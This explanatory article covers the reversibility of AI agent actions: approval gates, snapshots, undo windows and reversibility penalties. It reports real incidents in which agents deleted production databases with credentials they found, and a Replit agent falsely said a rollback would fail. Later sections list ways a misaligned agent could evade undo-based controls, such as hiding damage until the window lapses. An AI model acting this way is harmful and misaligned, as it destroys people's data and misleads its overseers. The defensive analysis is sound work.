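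Waghmare and Sufi also tested a gate that requires a person's approval before any action in R2, R3 or R4. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to see where the gate would have paused the agent. Some runs contained malicious instructions, and the attack succeeded in 47 of them. The researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those 47. The gate would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule requiring approval before any action that writes something would have paused 18.

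All 11 extra cases depend on the assumption that fetching a web page can leak data. An agent can leak data this way by putting private information into the address it requests. But when the researchers treated fetching as ordinary reading, the gate also caught only 18.

Over 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, nine times more than the simpler rule, and interrupted about 22% of the agents' tool calls. The replay can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal, or whether people would have refused the right requests.

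### Snapshots, compensation and staged changes

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state before an action. Restoring it loses whatever has changed since, so a company that copies its records every night can lose up to a day's orders. Taking a snapshot just before each risky action reduces that loss if someone restores it quickly. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the software must confirm that the snapshot exists before the agent acts. If the software can't confirm this, the action returns to its original, less reversible class.

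A compensating action makes up for an effect that nobody can reverse exactly. In the 1980s, database researchers developed a method called a saga, which divides a long task into steps and gives each one a compensating step. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel and then finds that no rental car is available. The software cancels the hotel and then the flight, which may incur cancellation fees. If the agent has sent a mistaken email, it can only send a correction.

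Software can sometimes undo only part of a task. Zhai and colleagues' method does this when a user changes their instructions while an agent is working. It undoes the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and everything after it. In 1,008 test runs with simulated tools, the method produced results as good as starting again and wasted about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

With a staged commit, the agent prepares its changes as a draft, and they take effect only when someone approves them. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes how this works at Railway, which hosts software and databases. Customers collect changes to their systems, compare the draft with the current version, and can discard any change before they deploy the rest. There is no deadline for catching a mistake because the changes haven't taken effect, but useful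 changes must also wait for the review.

An undo command may not do what people expect. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that made its database changes permanent before returning a result, so a rollback command sent afterwards had nothing to undo. They also tested the documented way to undo a saved change in Git, a program that tracks versions of code. If the change completed a merge of two versions, the command restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way. Reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved plain-text draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Companies should test an undo method under realistic conditions before they let an agent rely on it.

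### The undo window

Let $W$ be the undo window, the period after an action during which someone can still undo it. Undoing works only if the review latency is shorter:

$$L < W$$

This is the earlier condition for review after the fact, with $W$ in place of the time to harm. If the deletion does no harm until the data are permanently erased, the company can control the time to harm by setting the length of the window.

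A 48-hour window for restoring deleted data is long enough if engineers respond in 45 minutes, but it can expire over a weekend. If an agent deletes a database at 5 pm on Friday and nobody looks until 9 am on Monday, the data will have been unrecoverable for 16 hours. A longer window would cover weekends and holidays, but it takes more storage and may conflict with a promise to erase customers' data promptly.

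The chance of responding in time affects whether an agent should act at once. In the example above, a wrong action costs 2 if the company undoes it and 12 if it doesn't. If the company succeeds in undoing it with probability $q$, acting at once is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4\,[\,2q + 12(1-q)\,] = 1.2 + 4q$$

This exceeds 5, the value of waiting, only if $q$ is above 95%, so an undo button that works 90% of the time would not be enough.

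### Nine seconds to delete, two days to recover

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, an account by the company's founder, Jer Crane, identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway.

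The agent looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. The agent used it to delete the volume with one command, which took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but nothing in the case suggests a hidden aim.

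Railway let customers undo a deletion made through its website for 48 hours, but not one made through its API, the interface that programs use. The volume's backups also seemed to be gone. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but still didn't know more than 30 hours later whether the data could be recovered. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people were arriving to collect their cars.

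*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway both confirmed the data was restored on Sunday, and that the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive stepped in. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, writes that the customer has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway keeps offsite copies of customers' data in case of disasters, and the backups were still available, although the deletion had made them look unavailable.

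Noticing the deletion took at most ten minutes and restoring the data took 30 minutes, but about two days passed between the deletion and the recovery. With the same undo window that the website offered, PocketOS could probably have reversed the deletion itself on Friday afternoon.

Crane had good reason to fear that the loss was permanent. A Railway employee had told another customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a deletion eleven days earlier. The PocketOS deletion looked like R4 but was R3, because recovery was possible, but only with Railway's help. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) has since announced the same 48-hour delay for API deletions, and Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

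In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). Overseers can't rely on an agent to tell them whether they can undo its actions. A misaligned agent could make the same false statement deliberately, so that nobody tries to undo its actions until it is too late.

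Other companies recovered less. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) reports the loss of months of work.

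### Training agents to avoid irreversible effects

Researchers have also tried to train agents to avoid irreversible actions in the first place. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability, which measures how many states an agent has made harder to reach. Let $s_t$ be the current state, $b_t$ the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing, and $\text{reach}(x, s)$ a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$. With $|S|$ possible states, the penalty is

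$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\text{reach}(b_t, s) - \text{reach}(s_t, s),\ 0\big)$$

If an agent can easily reach ten states and a deletion puts four of them permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.4. The penalty is measured against doing nothing because an agent penalized for every irreversible change since the start of its task would have a reason to stop other people from making such changes, for example by preventing a customer from closing an account.

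In 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. These goals can be chosen at random. Deleting a database would make many goals harder to achieve, so it would get a large penalty. The penalty also applies when the agent's ability increases, which discourages it from collecting passwords or other power that its task doesn't require.

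Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues introduced reversibility-aware reinforcement learning in 2021. In this method, a neural network learns from past experience which of two situations tends to come first. If a broken vase always comes after an intact one, breaking it is probably irreversible. If two situations come in either order equally often, the agent can probably move back and forth between them.

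Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, object that this method never undoes a damaging step. They combined a penalty for actions the agent seldom manages to reverse with a rollback that returns it to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. They tested the combination in two simple simulated environments, running each version of the agent for 100,000 episodes. In CliffWalking, the agent crosses a small grid and loses 100 points each time it steps off a cliff. In Taxi, it must pick up a passenger and deliver them to the right place.

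| Average per episode | Ordinary agent | Penalty only | Rollback only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking: falls | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| CliffWalking: score | −400 | −428 | −175 | −180 |
| Taxi: illegal pick-ups and drop-offs | 110 | 112 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Taxi: score | −1,653 | −1,686 | −552 | −567 |

Rollback produced all of the improvement. The penalty alone made the agent slightly worse than an ordinary one, and adding the penalty to rollback also lowered the score.

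The agents probably didn't become much more careful. In Taxi, the full method undid about 112 moves per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal moves the ordinary agent made, so its agent seems to have kept trying illegal moves. In CliffWalking, a fall lowers the score by 99 points more than an ordinary step does, so the 2.2 falls that rollback prevented account for about 218 of the 220 points the full method gained.

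These results support building undo into an agent's tools more than they support training it to be cautious. But the environments have only 48 and 500 states, and the software could always return the agent to its exact earlier state, which a company can't do after its agent has sent an email.

### What undoing can't repair

If an agent emails customer records to a stranger, the stranger will still have them even if the company restores all its databases. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat an intended message to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it later. Releasing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is a disclosure with much wider effects. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn in the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research that once the weights are public, the risks spread internationally and irreversibly because people can remove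 the safeguards fairly easily.

Undoing an action can also destroy work that other people have done since. Suppose an agent damages a database at noon, and the company takes 200 orders an hour. Restoring the noon snapshot at 12:10 loses about 33 orders, while restoring it at noon the next day loses 4,800. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, a rollback discards every change made after the saved point, including database changes.

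Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways to undo an agent's edit to a file that a colleague had since changed. Restoring the old file erased the colleague's work every time. A guard that blocked the restore if the file had changed kept the colleague's work, but left the agent's edit in place. The third method, a merge, removed only the agent's edit if the colleague had changed a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged if both had changed the same line.

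An undo command is a control action that can itself be unsafe. For example, a misaligned agent with permission to restore snapshots could remove a security fix by restoring a snapshot taken before it. An analyst should therefore give undo commands their own STPA entries.

Reversible steps can also combine into an irreversible result. A company can rebuild its database from a backup, or make a new backup from its database, so deleting either one is reversible, but deleting both is not. An agent could also remove the means of undoing a change through actions that look harmless. If the system keeps only the ten latest snapshots and an agent makes a damaging change and then takes ten more, no snapshot from before the change will remain.

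A fixed label for each tool can't catch such combinations, just as a list of permitted commands can't catch commands run in the wrong order. Waghmare and Sufi's gate covers one of these combinations. Once an agent has read data, the gate treats any call that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

Doing nothing can also be irreversible. While an agent waits for approval, an attacker may exploit a weakness it was about to repair, or the last good backup may expire. Suppose that, in the worked example, the opportunity disappears during the wait with probability $z$. Waiting is then worth $6(1-z) - 1$, which is less than the 1.2 from acting at once if $z$ exceeds about 63%. If the delay also causes new damage, the threshold for acting at once is even lower.

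Relative reachability does not penalize an agent for failing to prevent an irreversible loss, such as letting the last backup expire when the agent could have saved it. This is because it compares the agent's effects with those of doing nothing.

### Fast when reversible, slow when not

These arguments support a combined rule. Let $c$ be the full cost of an action that someone later undoes, including harm in the meantime and other people's lost work, and let $D$ be the loss that the company can bear. The agent may act at once if

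$$L < W \quad\text{and}\quad c \le D$$

When an action cannot be undone, the agent waits until someone has checked and approved it. If waiting would itself cause irreversible harm, the company needs a faster reviewer or an emergency action approved in advance.

Under the rule, the agent that moves a customer database can back up, copy and verify the records at full speed. It can also switch traffic to the new database without asking, as long as the old one keeps receiving new orders so that the company can switch back. It has to ask a person before it deletes the old records. That person gets one request instead of five and can spend more time on it.

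Several people who work with agents endorse versions of this rule. Abdelwahab sums up Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Waghmare and Sufi include the same idea in their suggested policies. Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Zhai and colleagues recommend adding compensating actions to tools and moving irreversible steps later in a task, when users have had more time to correct their instructions. Bengio and colleagues, however, list ten principles for managing the risks of agents that include interruptibility and human oversight but not reversibility.

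Reversible actions still need a rate limit, because undoing them takes time. An agent that acts every two seconds can make 1,440 changes in 48 minutes. If a person needs two minutes to check and undo each change, undoing them all would take 48 hours of nonstop work.

The rule is much weaker against a misaligned agent, which can look for actions that only appear reversible. It could start with the labels that makers give their tools, which may be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 481 tools themselves and found 20 that needed approval under their labels but would have run without it under the makers' labels. The agent could also describe an irreversible action as reversible when it asks for permission, so the approval screen should use separate software to determine whether the action can be undone.

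An agent could also avoid the undo window. In the PocketOS case, Railway had built a 48-hour delay into its website, but the agent used a route without the delay, apparently not intending to evade a safeguard. An agent that wanted to cause permanent damage would have a reason to search for such a route. The company therefore has to enforce the delay in the database service, where it applies to every command.

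An agent can also get around an undo window by hiding the damage, because the window usually starts when the agent acts, not when someone notices. If deletions can be undone for 48 hours, an agent that hides one for that long makes it permanent. The company can prevent this by keeping the old data until a reviewer has confirmed the deletion, however long that takes, and by storing it where the agent can't delete or overwrite it.

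Undoing an agent's action, like blocking a tool call, leaves the agent free to try again, and the agent may have learned how quickly people respond. The company should therefore suspend an agent after any suspicious action, even if the company has repaired all the damage. It should also keep the agent's logs separate from the data it restores, because a rollback might otherwise erase the evidence of what the agent did.
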